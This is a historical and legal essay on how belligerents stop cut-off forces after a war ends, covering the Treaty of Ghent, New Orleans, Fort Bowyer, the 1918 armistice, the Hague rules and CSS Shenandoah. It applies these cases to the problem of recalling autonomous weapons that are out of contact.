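# Stopping forces that have not heard the war is over: cut-off units, stale orders and the recall of autonomous weapons

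## Why units go on fighting after their orders have lost their purpose

Military forces sometimes go on fighting after a war has ended, or after their own side has changed what it wants from them. Usually the news has not reached them. Sometimes it has but they do not believe it, and sometimes their orders had no end date. Most of these forces are cut-off units, which are forces, crewed or uncrewed, that their commanders cannot reach.

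During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, the Soviet submarine B-59 was cut off from Soviet command for two days. Nathan Leys describes the episode in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, a 2020 article in the Yale Journal of International Law. American warships were dropping practice depth charges to make the submarine surface. The temperature on board had reached 45 degrees Celsius, and the officers feared that a world war had already started. They had nuclear-tipped torpedoes and, according to Leys, who relies here on a newspaper article, authority to fire them without asking Moscow again. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, did not believe that the Americans were attacking and refused his consent, which Soviet rules required for a launch. The crisis ended the next day. Like B-59's officers, who had to guess whether a war had begun,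 a unit cut off at the end of a war is armed and without news, and has to guess whether the war is over.

A stale order is one that a force still follows after the situation that justified it has ended. A recall is a message telling a force to stop or return, and it works only if the force receives and accepts it. Under expiry, a force's authority to fight ends at a set time unless a commander renews it, so no message is needed. A ceasefire is an agreed stop to fighting, which may be local or temporary. An armistice is a formal agreement between belligerents to suspend hostilities, which does not by itself make peace.

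Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Lawyers and officials dispute the wording of the definition, but Leys finds that the competing versions share a core of independence in selecting and engaging targets. His standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radar emissions and dives onto their source without anyone approving the particular strike.

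### Why armies let units act without contact

Armies have good reasons for preparing their units to fight out of contact. Most modern Western doctrine on this is called mission command. Commanders tell subordinates the purpose of an operation and leave them to choose how to achieve it, so that they can act when nobody can reach them. The U.S. Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) justifies this approach by the nature of war, in which no plan can foresee everything, no single person knows enough to make every important decision, and the officer on the spot often understands the battle better than headquarters does.

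The idea came from Prussia, where reformers took it up after Napoleon defeated its army at Jena. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, spread it under the name *Auftragstaktik* ("mission tactics"). The Americans had a version by 1905. Under it, if an order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change on the way, the officer writing it was to avoid detailed instructions, stress the objective and leave the means open.

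Instead of detailed instructions, a unit carries the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and end state (the conditions the commander wants when the operation ends). The intent is meant to let subordinates act "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned".

In theory, this should protect against stale orders. A subordinate who knows the purpose of an order should be able to see when that purpose has gone, and the Army expects him to show initiative precisely when current orders are "no longer relevant". Losing contact with units would seem more dangerous in an army that taught only literal obedience.

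Intent normally covers an operation, but governments end wars, often far away and for reasons nobody at the front can observe. Suppose a garrison has orders to close a strait to enemy supplies. On the morning after an armistice, its commander sees a ship in the strait. As far as he can tell, the purpose he was given still holds, and the more faithfully he serves it, the worse the result. He also cannot learn much from silence, because he was told to expect it. His radio would be silent if the enemy were jamming it or had destroyed his headquarters, but also if the war were over and nobody knew where to find him.

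The U.S. Army acknowledges another weakness, though in a different context. Mission command depends on what the Army calls shared understanding between commander and subordinate, which it describes as "perishable" because the two must keep communicating to maintain it. A cut-off unit's understanding of the war therefore gets worse over time, but the unit keeps the same authority to use force that it had when contact failed.

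How far soldiers really work this way is uncertain. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) explains that "mission command" had come to mean a philosophy, a staff function and a set of information systems, and that the 2019 manual restored the older phrase "command and control" to separate them. An article from Joint Base Langley-Eustis quotes General Townsend, who headed Army training at the time, as admitting that many in the Army find mission command "confusing or insincere" because practice differs from doctrine. This gap matters here because an officer whose superiors have always decided everything for him will probably keep following his last order when contact fails, having nothing else to go on.

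### Four ways the stop can fail

To stop a cut-off unit, its commanders need a set time for the fighting to end, a message that gets through, and a recipient who accepts it. Without all three, they have to rely on an earlier order that expires on its own, and any of these can be missing.

Often nobody has set a clear time to stop fighting. Negotiators may sign an agreement on one day and make it effective on another, and a ceasefire may apply to one part of the front but not the next. A unit can then have the news, believe it, and still not know whether it may fire. Better radios do not solve this problem, because the fault is in the agreement or in the orders that pass it on.

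Even when the time to stop fighting is clear, the order may not reach every unit. Leys grants that communications have improved enormously in two centuries, but he expects a capable enemy to attack communications networks early in any war between major powers. The warring sides would therefore damage the equipment they need to end the fighting, and it would still be damaged on the day they agreed to stop.

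A unit may also receive the message and not believe it. Leys describes the Japanese holdouts of the Second World War, soldiers who went on fighting or hiding after Japan surrendered, as men who were unaware "(or did not believe)" that the war had ended. The best known, Hiroo Onoda, took three decades to give himself up. More leaflets and louder broadcasts help a soldier who has not heard the news, but they may harden one who thinks the enemy is printing the leaflets. This suspicion is reasonable, because an enemy would gain a great deal from a forged order to stop fighting, and a force that obeyed any such order would be easy to disarm. The suspicious soldier lacks authentication, a way to check that an order comes from someone entitled to give it.

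Finally, the order may have had no end date. Mission command allows one, but in *Auftragstaktik* a commander gives a goal, the resources to reach it and a time frame. That time frame is a deadline, and a subordinate who misses a deadline ordinarily keeps trying. An end date would end his authority to attack at that hour whether or not he had succeeded, which is a much stranger thing to write into an order.

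A U.S. Army manual prints, as a model order, a letter of April 1864 in which Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up the Confederate army opposite him and get into the enemy's interior "as far as you can", doing all the damage he could to its war resources. The order is good by the manual's standards because it gives Sherman an objective and lets him choose how to achieve it. Its only limit is what he can manage, so if the war had ended that summer, Sherman would have needed a messenger to tell him.

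If an order expires on its own, a lost or disbelieved recall message does much less harm, because the force stops anyway. But the force also stops if the enemy cuts the link while the war is still on.

The deliberate refuser is a different case. He knows that his side has stopped, accepts that the news is true, and fights on because he rejects the decision. He may look exactly like a holdout to the people he is shooting at, and he has good reason to claim afterwards that he never heard the news. But he is disobeying a current order, not following a stale one. A clearer deadline, a faster messenger or better proof of identity will not change his mind. This is a problem of authority, so his commanders have to discipline him, bargain with him, or help the former enemy catch him. Anyone planning a recall should expect some refusers and not count them as evidence that the message was badly sent.

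### From holdouts to machines

The comparison between cut-off soldiers and autonomous weapons was in print by 2016, when the researcher Jeremy Straub discussed drones that nobody could call back as a possible deterrent. According to Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Straub likened a swarm of such drones to both the nuclear weapons of the Cold War and the Japanese holdouts. These drones are the closest machine equivalent to a soldier who deliberately refuses to stop fighting, except that their makers decide this in advance. Leys describes a case in which they might want to do so. American weapons stationed in South Korea could be programmed to strike if the North invaded and to cut off all communication with their commanders at that moment, so that the South Koreans could be sure that Washington would not back out. He warns that a computer glitch or a large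 military exercise could set them off.

Weapons can also be cut off without anyone intending it. In another of the 2018 scenarios, the United States and China are at war in the South China Sea. Before each side destroys much of the other's satellite network, the Americans send out a handful of stealthy autonomous submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese naval vessel they meet. Two weeks later the United Nations brokers a ceasefire so that the two countries can negotiate an armistice. One of the submersibles then sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot recall the submersibles until they rebuild the satellite network, and China breaks off the talks. The United States wants to keep the ceasefire, but it cannot reach the submersibles, and their orders have no end date.

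In the 2020 article, Leys named the difficulty the "Battle of New Orleans" problem, after the battle that British and American troops fought in January 1815, when negotiators had already signed a peace treaty. He calls the ability of autonomous weapons to fight without contact "both a feature and a bug". His example is the American Mk 60 CAPTOR, a mine in the form of a moored launcher that detected and classified submarines and released a torpedo at them. Leys imagines such a launcher in a crucial shipping lane, out of contact since before a ceasefire, when an enemy warship approaches. It might attack "under the mistaken assumption that hostilities were ongoing", which could wreck peace talks and destroy the other side's trust in any promise to hold fire.

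The example is sound with one correction. The description Leys quotes is of an anti-submarine weapon, so the approaching warship would have to be a submarine. His wording also implies that the mine makes assumptions, but it has only a target description and a torpedo, and it does not measure whether the war is over. The soldiers at New Orleans lacked a fact that would have mattered to them, but the same fact would have made no difference to a CAPTOR unless an engineer had built a way for the mine to receive it.

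Militaries are moving towards such weapons because the radio link is a weakness. Leys points to CODE, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA to let groups of drones work together where an enemy has blocked satellite communications. Heins (2018), then an Air Force major at the Naval War College, argues in *Letting Go of the Loop* that the United States should be ready to do without a control link because an enemy can track, jam or hijack it. He accepts that this removes the human failsafe, and he proposes to reduce the risk by extending mission command to machines. He writes that acting on a commander's wishes without his approval is "precisely how autonomous weapons must function".

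This approach keeps the part of mission command that makes a force go on fighting and drops most of what might make it stop. A commander explains the purpose to a human subordinate, who is supposed to notice when events have overtaken it. Heins would build trust in machines by training them, but he says they will be best prepared for the scenarios they meet in training, and a sudden peace is not an obvious scenario to include. Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons whom Leys cites, had a related worry. She argued that choosing and ranking targets means matching means to ends, which is a commander's work, so a weapon that does it takes over decisions that higher headquarters has so far kept for itself.

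### Where the comparison breaks down

A machine has no doubts, hunger or wish to go home that might lead it to stop fighting. On B-59, Arkhipov looked at the same evidence as his fellow officers and came to a different view. Heins counts it as an advantage that computerised systems, once trained, will all perform alike, and for many purposes it is. Every machine in a fleet running the same software will also make the same mistake about a ceasefire at the same time. However, heat, exhaustion and fear were pushing B-59's officers towards firing, and a machine feels none of these. Human doubt is an unreliable safeguard, and Arkhipov's is a single case.

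Hunger and homesickness also wear a human force down. Leys describes the Japanese holdouts as "essentially harmless", by which he means that a few riflemen stranded on Pacific islands could not make Japan's promise of peace worthless. That seems right about relations between states, though people who lived near an armed holdout might have disagreed with the phrase. He draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who held that coercion works only if the threat comes with a believable assurance that the violence will stop. A government whose autonomous submarines are still hunting cannot give that assurance, however sincerely it wants peace.

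The other limit favours the machine, because its makers can set its orders to expire. A soldier can disregard an expiry date, or extend it in good faith because he thinks his comrades are still fighting, but software will lose its authority to attack at the set hour unless it is faulty or someone has tampered with it. Leys proposes a switch that would put a weapon on the defensive after a fixed period without word from its commanders, and a faint radio signal to tell it whether the war is still on. Neither requires the weapon to understand anything about the peace. But both have to be installed before launch, when the people ordering the weapon are mainly worried that it will stop too soon.

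## Setting the hour at which fighting must stop

Britain and the United States went to war in June 1812 and opened peace talks in August 1814 at Ghent, in what is now Belgium. The negotiators knew that news of a peace would travel slowly, so they wrote rules that allowed for the delay. The "Battle of New Orleans" problem also comes from their treaty, but its name is based on a mistake about when the war ended.

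### New Orleans, 8 January 1815

During the talks the British government sent an army to the Gulf of Mexico to gain control of the mouth of the Mississippi. Its first choice of commander died at Baltimore, and in October it appointed Major-General Sir Edward Pakenham. *Instructions to Major-General Sir Edward Pakenham for the New Orleans Campaign* (The War of 1812 Magazine, 2011) contains his orders. Headwinds delayed him, and he joined the army nine miles from New Orleans on Christmas Day, the day after the delegates in Ghent signed the treaty.

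General Andrew Jackson's Americans were waiting behind a ditch and a parapet about a thousand yards long, with the Mississippi protecting one end and an impassable wood the other. Major-General John Lambert, who commanded the British reserve, described the line in a despatch that The Gazette published in London two months later. He reported about eight heavy guns along it and twelve more across the river that could sweep the ground in front from the side.

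Pakenham tested the line on 28 December, failed to break it with artillery on 1 January, and then waited for two more regiments. For 8 January, he planned to send Colonel William Thornton across the river during the night to capture the twelve guns and turn them on Jackson's men. Thornton crossed late, with far fewer troops than planned, and by the time he took the guns Pakenham had gone ahead with the main assault over 650 yards of open ground. Pakenham was mortally wounded when he went forward to encourage his men, and so was his second-in-command, Samuel Gibbs. Lambert took over and called off the attack, which had lasted little more than half an hour.

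The British lost 291 killed, 1,262 wounded and 484 missing or captured. The Americans lost 13 killed, 39 wounded and 19 missing or captured. Historians agree less about how many men took part. The War of 1812 Magazine puts Pakenham's force at some 5,400 and Jackson's at 4,000, while other counts are about 8,000 and 5,700, perhaps because they include reserves and the troops on the far bank.

### What the two generals knew

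Neither general knew that the delegates had signed, though the Americans knew about the talks. In September the governor of Louisiana had told his militia that he still hoped for an honourable peace and that they should prepare for the worst.

Pakenham had fuller instructions. On 24 October Earl Bathurst, the British Secretary of State for War and the Colonies, wrote him a secret letter about what to do if he heard, while fighting, that negotiators in Europe had signed a peace and sent it to America for the President to ratify. Earlier instructions had not covered this case. Bathurst told him to keep fighting "until you shall have official information that The President has actually ratified". Someone with proper authority would bring him that information. Until then he was to treat the end of the war as doubtful. He should not miss a chance of a major success, risk serious losses for a small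 advantage, or let the hope of peace put his army in danger.

In these orders, Bathurst told Pakenham to disregard any peace deal that the President had not yet ratified, because the Americans might refuse it and leave a British army that had relaxed too early facing an enemy still at war. The historian Ronald Drez, in an account that the Associated Press (2015) carried for the battle's bicentenary, overstates this when he reads the orders as telling Pakenham to fight on regardless of any peace deal. Bathurst named the event that would end the fighting and the kind of messenger who would announce it, but he could not name a date because he did not know when the delegates would sign or how the President would respond.

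Pakenham would therefore still have had orders to fight even if a courier had reached him with news of the signing on the morning of the battle. The news might have affected how he fought, because an assault on a strong line looks worse when the war will probably be over in weeks, and Bathurst had warned him about losses of that kind.

### Was it peacetime?

Britain and the United States were still at war when Jackson won the battle, 39 days before the American ratification. Under Article 1 of the treaty, hostilities by land and sea were to cease "as soon as this Treaty shall have been ratified by both parties". Article 11 made the treaty binding once both sides had ratified it without changes and exchanged the ratifications, which they were to do in Washington within four months. The United States ratified on 16 February 1815, and the exchange followed on 17 February. These terms do not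 support Leys's statement that the two armies met "during peacetime" because their governments had already signed the treaty. Nor do they support the introduction to the National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent*, which places Jackson's victory "after the official peace".

The negotiators also expected fighting in the interval and did not intend the signing itself to stop it. Article 1 required each side to return places it had taken during the war "or which may be taken after the signing of this Treaty", apart from some disputed islands in Passamaquoddy Bay.

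If Pakenham had taken New Orleans, Article 1 of the Treaty of Ghent would have required Britain to return it. Some writers think Britain would have kept the city, because it did not accept that France had been entitled to sell Louisiana to the United States. Bathurst, however, had refused to let Pakenham promise the inhabitants independence or Spanish rule, since a peace might oblige them to submit to the American government again. Britain could still have broken the treaty, but neither its text nor Bathurst's orders suggest a plan to do so.

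Leys's comparison between Jackson's men and an autonomous launcher that fires after a ceasefire therefore fails on one point. Jackson's men were right to assume that the war was still on, whereas the launcher's fire would break an agreement already in force. Leys's worry about such weapons does not depend on the example, but the correction matters to anyone drafting a ceasefire. The stopping time had not yet arrived at New Orleans, so even with perfect communications both generals would have learned only that it was still to come.

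### Fort Bowyer

After the defeat Lambert took the army along the coast to attack Fort Bowyer, which protected Mobile. He landed some 5,000 troops seven miles east of the fort on 8 February, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *Battles of Fort Bowyer in the War of 1812*. The Trust's *Second Fort Bowyer* lists 1,400 British troops engaged against 375 Americans. Lambert's engineers dug a siege line under fire so that cannon could reach the fort's weak landward side. According to an early *Life of Gen. Jackson*, the British raised a flag at about ten o'clock on 11 February, and the American officers agreed that holding out would only waste lives. Their commander, Lawrence, surrendered the garrison on 12 February.

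The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Fort Bowyer* reports that about 30 British and 10 Americans were killed or wounded. The British commanders learned of the treaty two days after the surrender and 52 days after it was signed.

According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama, the British still wanted the Gulf Coast and New Orleans as bargaining chips to win concessions from the American negotiators. By February the negotiations had been over for seven weeks. The siege was lawful because neither side was yet bound to stop, but anyone attacking to improve Britain's position at Ghent was following a stale order. The reason for an attack can disappear before the war legally ends, as it did here. Bathurst would have replied that the President might still refuse the treaty, which would make the captured ground useful again.

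When Lambert heard about the signing, he did not go on to take Mobile, although Bathurst's instructions to Pakenham would have allowed it. According to the Historical Marker Database, Jackson informed him on 6 March that the United States had ratified the treaty. Lambert chose to wait for confirmation from his own government and did not hand back the fort until 25 March. On the same day, Lawrence went before a court-martial in New Orleans for surrendering it.

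### The timetable at sea

On land the negotiators could use ratification as the stopping point, because there were few armies and couriers could find them. Warships and privateers were scattered over several oceans, and their crews had a financial reason to continue, because a court could award a captured ship to its captors as a prize. Bathurst wrote Pakenham a separate letter about dividing prize money between the army and the navy.

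To deal with this, Article 2 set two requirements. Immediately after ratification, both governments were to send their forces orders to cease hostilities. They also had to return any vessel that either side captured after a set number of days, which depended on where the capture happened. The dates below are counted from the exchange of ratifications on 17 February 1815.

| Where the capture happened | Days allowed | Last day on which captors could keep a prize |
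|---|---|---|
| North American coast from 23° to 50° north, and out to 36° west | 12 | 1 March |
| Rest of the Atlantic north of the equator, the British and Irish Channels, the Gulf of Mexico, the West Indies | 30 | 19 March |
| North Seas, Baltic, Mediterranean | 40 | 29 March |
| Atlantic from the equator south to the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 | 18 April |
| Everywhere else south of the equator | 90 | 18 May |
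| Everywhere else in the world | 120 | 17 June |

The time allowed for each area grows with its distance from Washington, where the two governments were to exchange ratifications, so news of the peace would start there. The American coast therefore has the shortest time, while the Channel has thirty days even though it is much nearer to Ghent. The negotiators estimated how long a ship would need to carry the news to the most distant captain in each area.

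If an American warship captured a British one off Madeira three days after the exchange, the Americans could keep her, because the limit in the eastern Atlantic was thirty days. A capture near Tristan da Cunha in late March would also stand, because the island is just south of the Cape's latitude, where the limit was ninety days. If a ship was taken at the end of June in the Sunda Strait, between Java and Sumatra, the captor would have to return her, because the ninety-day limit there had expired six weeks earlier.

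These limits gave courts an easy test, because a judge needed only the date and the ship's position and did not have to decide what a captain had heard or whether he was lying about it. They also produced some odd results at the boundaries. In early March a prize taken at 37 degrees west had to be returned, but one taken a little further east did not. The equator crosses Borneo, so on 1 June a captain off its coast could keep a ship he took north of the line but had to return one he took south of it. He would also have needed to know his longitude or latitude fairly accurately, and a captor had an interest in misreporting it.

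The few recorded journeys suggest that the estimates were reasonable but not generous. Jackson's message of 6 March reached Lambert 17 days after the exchange, well within the thirty days allowed for the Gulf. Lambert's despatch of 10 January from New Orleans took 57 days to reach London. That makes the thirty days allowed for the Channel look tight, although Washington is closer to Britain than New Orleans is, and a ship carrying news of peace might have gone faster.

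Article 1 ended hostilities everywhere on ratification, "without exception of places or persons". The deadlines in Article 2 settled only who kept a captured ship, and did not make fighting lawful in the meantime. A captain who had received the order to stop was bound by it however many days remained. Because the treaty's remedy for a late capture was to return the ship, it offered none for men killed in a late action.

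For this reason the Ghent timetable is a poor model for the autonomous submersibles in Leys's scenarios. It worked because most captures could be returned. Sinking a ship with a torpedo cannot be undone, so a grace period would only allow the submersibles to sink ships for more days.

In Article 9, both governments also promised to end hostilities with the Native American nations they were fighting and to restore the possessions and rights those nations had held in 1811, provided each nation stopped fighting when notified of the ratification. None of these nations signed the treaty, so the negotiators relied on notice to them instead of setting a date.

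### One hour for everyone

The armistice of 11 November 1918, which stopped the fighting between Germany and the Allies on the Western Front, used a simpler method that most people know. The delegates signed before dawn and agreed that the fighting would end at eleven o'clock that morning.

A single hour removes most of the difficulties of the Ghent table. A soldier needs a watch, but does not have to work out which zone he is in. Neighbouring units stop together, so no battalion has to hold its fire while the enemy in the next sector may still shoot at it. Both sides can tell whether a shot came too late. But the method depends on telling everyone in time, which armies in fixed positions with telephones and radios can hope to do in a few hours. By their own estimates, the negotiators at Ghent would have had to pick an hour at least four months away to cover the whole world, and let the war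 continue everywhere until then.

A delay between signing and stopping does harm even when everybody knows about the armistice. An attack breaks no agreement until the set hour, so a commander may still attack to gain a better position in case the armistice fails, or because he has no order to call off an attack he planned the day before. His men have every reason to avoid risking their lives when they know the war will end within hours.

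The longer delay at Ghent gives some idea of the possible scale. Known losses on the Gulf Coast between signing and ratification come to more than 2,200 killed, wounded and missing on both sides, counting the probe of 28 December, the main battle and Fort Bowyer. Nearly all of them fell in the main battle on 8 January. The armies would have fought that battle even if the treaty had taken effect on signing, because it began 15 days later and the news needed about seven weeks to arrive. The ratification clause affected only whether the deaths counted as having occurred in war or in peace. Only faster ships, or an earlier instruction from London to hold off during the talks, could have prevented them.

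### The duty to tell the troops

The regulations annexed to the 1907 Hague Convention on the laws of land warfare set rules for stopping a land war (National Security Archive, 1907). Under Article 36, if the parties to an armistice set no duration, either may resume fighting at any time, as long as it warns the enemy as the terms require. Article 37 allows a general armistice, which suspends the warring states' operations everywhere, or a local one, which suspends them only between parts of their armies within a fixed radius. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the state of war keeps all its legal consequences during an armistice.

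Article 38 requires the parties to notify an armistice "officially and in good time" to the competent authorities and to the troops, and fighting stops immediately after the notification or on the date fixed. If the parties fix no date, each unit's stopping time depends on when the news reaches it. That is fair to the unit, but a cut-off battalion may lawfully go on shooting for a week after its neighbours have stopped. If the parties fix a date, the same stopping time applies to everyone, and the duty to notify "in good time" requires governments to get word out before then. Article 38 does not settle what happens to a unit that nobody managed to tell before that date.

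Article 39 leaves the parties to agree what contact is allowed in the war zone with the inhabitants, and between the inhabitants of the two sides. This could matter to a cut-off garrison as well as to trade and families, since local people may be the first to bring the garrison news of the peace.

The states that signed the Convention undertook to instruct their "armed land forces", so the regulations do not cover submarine crews or Leys's submersibles. The Convention also applied only if every country in the war was a party to it. Its drafters assumed that a notice goes to people, but nobody can notify a weapon that has no receiver. The "date fixed" is easier to apply to such a weapon, because a programmer can load a date into its clock.

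Governments now end many wars with ceasefires that are neither Hague armistices nor peace treaties. The American Red Cross' *Ceasefires and IHL* (2025) (IHL is international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war) describes these ceasefires as binding agreements that usually cover a length of time and an area. Governments may leave the terms unpublished, as the United States, Israel and Iran did with the ceasefire they entered on 23 June 2025. Soldiers may still learn the hour through their chain of command, but outsiders cannot check whether a missile that lands that evening is a breach, and a cut-off unit listening to foreign news broadcasts will not learn when it must stop fighting.

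### Choosing the terms

Negotiators have to decide whether to count the deadline for ending hostilities from signature or from ratification. Waiting for ratification protects each side if the other signs and then backs out, which was Bathurst's concern, but the war continues while lawmakers deliberate. Counting from signature saves those weeks if the news can travel quickly, but one army may stand down for a treaty that never takes effect. One solution is to stop the fighting under a separate armistice that needs no ratification, while the politicians take longer over the peace. If the peace fails, each side can resume fighting after giving the agreed warning. Where everyone can be reached in hours, this seems clearly better than the Ghent arrangement.

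The choice between one deadline and several depends on how evenly the news spreads. At Ghent, the delay depended on distance, so the negotiators could set deadlines by area, using lines on a map that both navies could see. In a modern war, the delay would depend on communications. A headquarters might reach most of its forces within minutes but a few submarines or autonomous weapons only after days. Giving those few a later deadline would be dangerous because the enemy could not tell which submarines had received the order. Its warships would have to treat every contact as hostile until the last deadline passed, and some would fire first. A single deadline is therefore safer for mixed forces at close quarters. Staggered deadlines make sense mainly when the forces are in areas far enough apart for both sides to know which deadline applies.

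The length of the margin depends on the slowest unit that the governments are prepared to wait for. If the margin is too short, units that have not heard will break the agreement in good faith, while a long margin means more deaths among units that already know. Negotiators could only guess how long news would take to reach crews at sea, as they did at Ghent, but designers can set the delay for machines. Leys's example for his timed switch is 72 hours. If, at the moment of signing, both sides stopped telling their submersibles that the war was on, and the ceasefire took effect 72 hours later, every submersible that worked as designed would already have stopped hunting by then.

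Negotiators would have to know the longest shutdown timer on either side, but military planners have good reason to keep it secret. An enemy who learns that a submersible stops hunting after three days without radio contact could stop it by jamming its radio for that long.

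## Getting word to a force out of reach

A government that has agreed on an hour for the fighting to stop still has to tell units that are far away, hidden or moving. In 1865 a Confederate warship went on burning American ships for eleven weeks after General Robert E. Lee surrendered, while Confederate agents in England tried to recall it by post.

### The cruise of the Shenandoah

The Confederate navy secretly bought a British steamer, the Sea King, in October 1864. She left London on 8 October, supposedly for Bombay, met a supply ship carrying guns and officers near Madeira, and became CSS Shenandoah on 19 October. Her captain, James Waddell, had orders, with no end date, to find and destroy American merchant shipping in seas that earlier raiders had left alone. According to NCpedia's *Shenandoah, CSS*, his main target was the whaling fleet, because its losses would hurt New England, which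 he and many other Southerners blamed for the war.

Waddell took nine vessels on the way to Australia, eight in the Atlantic and one in the Indian Ocean. He reached Melbourne on 25 January 1865, repaired the ship, and left on 18 February with about forty stowaways, whom he enlisted at sea. In early April he burned four whalers in a harbour on Pohnpei, in the Caroline Islands. The last burned on 10 April, the day after Lee surrendered his army to Ulysses S. Grant.

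By then Waddell had taken 13 ships. He took the other 25 in a month, starting with a whaler in the Sea of Okhotsk on 28 May. The remaining 24 were in and around the Bering Sea, where American whalers had worked in safety for most of the war. Waddell took six of them on 22 June, one on 25 June, six on 26 June and eleven on 28 June. He burned 20 of the 24 and released the other four on bond, meaning that their captains signed a promise to pay a ransom. Two of the released ships took 474 prisoners to San Francisco. *CSS Shenandoah learns the war is over*, an article on History.com, puts the damage from the cruise at $1.6 million.

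### Two reports and a letter

The Susan & Abigail, one of the ships Waddell captured in the Bering Sea, had come from San Francisco. Her captain had a newspaper reporting that the Confederate government had fled its capital, Richmond, about ten weeks earlier, and Waddell learned that Lee had surrendered. The same newspaper carried a proclamation by the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, that the war would go on with renewed vigour.

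One common account dates this conversation to 27 June, the day before the last captures, but according to a list of the ship's prizes, Waddell burned the Susan & Abigail on 22 June. If the list is right, he took 18 more ships after he had seen the newspaper.

Waddell then sailed south, intending to attack San Francisco. On 2 August he stopped the Barracouta, a British merchant ship from that port. According to Klein, writing for History.com, an officer of the Shenandoah returned from the ship with Californian and German newspapers. Waddell now learned that the other main Confederate armies had surrendered in April and May and that Union troops had captured Davis, and he accepted that the war was over.

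Waddell's own side had already tried to tell him to stop. James D. Bulloch, the Confederate navy's agent in Liverpool, had written him an order, which the American Secretary of State, William Seward, later sent to his minister in London in *Mr. Seward to Mr. Adams* (1865). Bulloch listed the surrenders and the arrest of Davis, although he got the date of Lee's surrender wrong by five days. He directed Waddell to destroy no more American property and to end all offensive operations. He could not say what to do with the ship, because he did not know where she was or what state she was in, so he referred Waddell to a letter of October 1864 already on board. Waddell was to look after his crew, pay them off, and keep them away from the United States for the time being. Bulloch also told him that foreign ports would probably let him in to disarm.

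To deliver the order, the Confederates needed help from a neutral country. On 20 June James Mason, their representative in England, asked Earl Russell, the British foreign secretary, to send it unsealed through British consuls at Nagasaki, Shanghai and the Sandwich Islands (now Hawaii). Russell agreed and offered to send it to colonial and naval authorities as well. On 12 July the Colonial Office sent copies to its governors, with an extra copy for Waddell.

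Mason's letter could not have saved the whalers. He wrote it two days before Waddell reached them, and a letter from London needed weeks or months to cross the world. Even with more time, it would probably not have reached Waddell, because every copy was waiting in a port and he sailed from the North Pacific to Liverpool without entering one.

The British also changed the terms while the letter was on its way. Early in June they had decided to let Confederate cruisers disarm in their ports, a concession they admitted went somewhat beyond international law. In August, after Washington reported that Waddell had kept burning ships after hearing of Lee's surrender, the Foreign Office proposed withdrawing the concession. On 7 September the Colonial Office told governors to detain Waddell's ship, by force if necessary, but still to give him Bulloch's letter, which advised him that he could safely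 come in.

### Should Waddell have stopped earlier?

In a letter to Russell, Waddell admitted to acts of war as late as 28 June but said in his defence that he had carried them out "in ignorance of the reverses sustained by our arms". He said he first heard of these reverses, and of the end of his government, from the Barracouta. This is hard to accept as written, because a man who had read the newspaper from the Susan & Abigail knew of at least one enormous reverse.

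Waddell had a better argument than the one he gave Russell. Lee commanded only one of several armies, and the newspaper that reported his defeat also reported that the Confederate president meant to fight on. It was an enemy newspaper, in the hands of a captain who was about to lose his ship and had good reason to say the war was over. No superior had ordered Waddell to stop. On this evidence, an officer could reasonably conclude in late June that the Confederacy was losing badly but still at war.

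Waddell's critics thought he had heard more than that. The Spectator, a London weekly, pointed out on 11 November 1865 that, by Northern accounts, the whalers had not sailed until they had clear news of the peace and plenty of proof. Waddell claimed to have had no reliable information before August, and the magazine remarked that by this he no doubt meant "information on which he chose to rely". A week later it doubted that the government could have acquitted him on the basis of his letter.

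The Northern account of the whalers is probably too simple. The Confederate forces west of the Mississippi did not surrender until 26 May, and a ship hunting in the Arctic in June would normally have left port before then. But Waddell could have been more cautious without proof that the war was over. He had already released four ships on bond, and he could have done the same with every ship he took after reading the newspaper. If the war was still on, the South would have had a claim to the bond money, and if it was over, the whalers would still have been afloat. The released ships could have gone back to whaling and warned others. But burning was the only choice that could not be reversed, and he burned ships repeatedly in the week when he had most reason to hesitate.

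Waddell's supporters also claimed an American precedent. Sir James Elphinstone, a British baronet, wrote to a London newspaper that a United States sloop had once done much the same thing. The U.S. State Department published an affidavit from William Skiddy, an American who had taken part in that affair, which it thought refuted the comparison.

### Liverpool, London and Geneva

After meeting the Barracouta, Waddell had the guns dismounted and stored below deck and the hull painted to look like a merchant ship's. He feared a court would hang his men as pirates if he went to an American port, so he sailed round Cape Horn to Liverpool, a voyage of more than 9,000 nautical miles. He did most of what Bulloch had asked in his letter without having seen it.

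James Waddell brought CSS Shenandoah into the River Mersey on 6 November 1865. Emerging Civil War's *Captain James Waddell of CSS Shenandoah* (2025) describes how he anchored near HMS Donegal, whose lieutenant came aboard and gave him "official intelligence" that the war was over. The crew lowered the Confederate flag at about ten o'clock. According to a newspaper story reprinted in New Zealand, Papers Past's *The Shenandoah*, Waddell's first question to the Liverpool pilot was whether the war had ended. He had believed for three months that it had, so if the story is true, he either wanted official confirmation or was preparing his defence.

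Britain gave the ship to the United States but released the crew, whom the American government wanted tried for piracy. In September the Law Officers, the British government's legal advisers, had said that the navy could seize the Shenandoah at sea and that a British court would, on the face of it, treat such a ship as a pirate. The ship was sailing without a commission from any recognised state, and its crew had been told that no nation still recognised the Confederate flag.

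On 9 January 1866 the Law Officers considered a statement by a witness named Temple, who said that the captain and crew of a prize had told Waddell in June that Lee had surrendered and the war was over. They doubted Temple, partly because the captain of a whaler taken on 26 June had not mentioned any such report in his formal protest. Temple's statement also did not show that a newspaper or letter had backed up the report. Even if Temple was right, they thought a jury might well doubt that Waddell had believed such improbable news, and without that belief he lacked the guilty mind that the crime required. They advised against a prosecution.

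Lord Clarendon, Russell's successor, gave the American minister, Charles Francis Adams, the same answer more bluntly. *Mr. Adams to Mr. Seward* includes two notes in which Clarendon held that nothing in the American papers showed Waddell making a capture after he had notice that the war had ended. Written depositions were no use to an English magistrate anyway, and a witness would have had to appear.

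The notes also show that Adams used Britain's help with the recall against it. He argued that by forwarding Bulloch's order, the British had shown that they knew all along how much authority he had over Confederate raiders and could have prosecuted him. Clarendon replied that Britain had acted at Mason's request, for a humane purpose that mainly benefited the United States.

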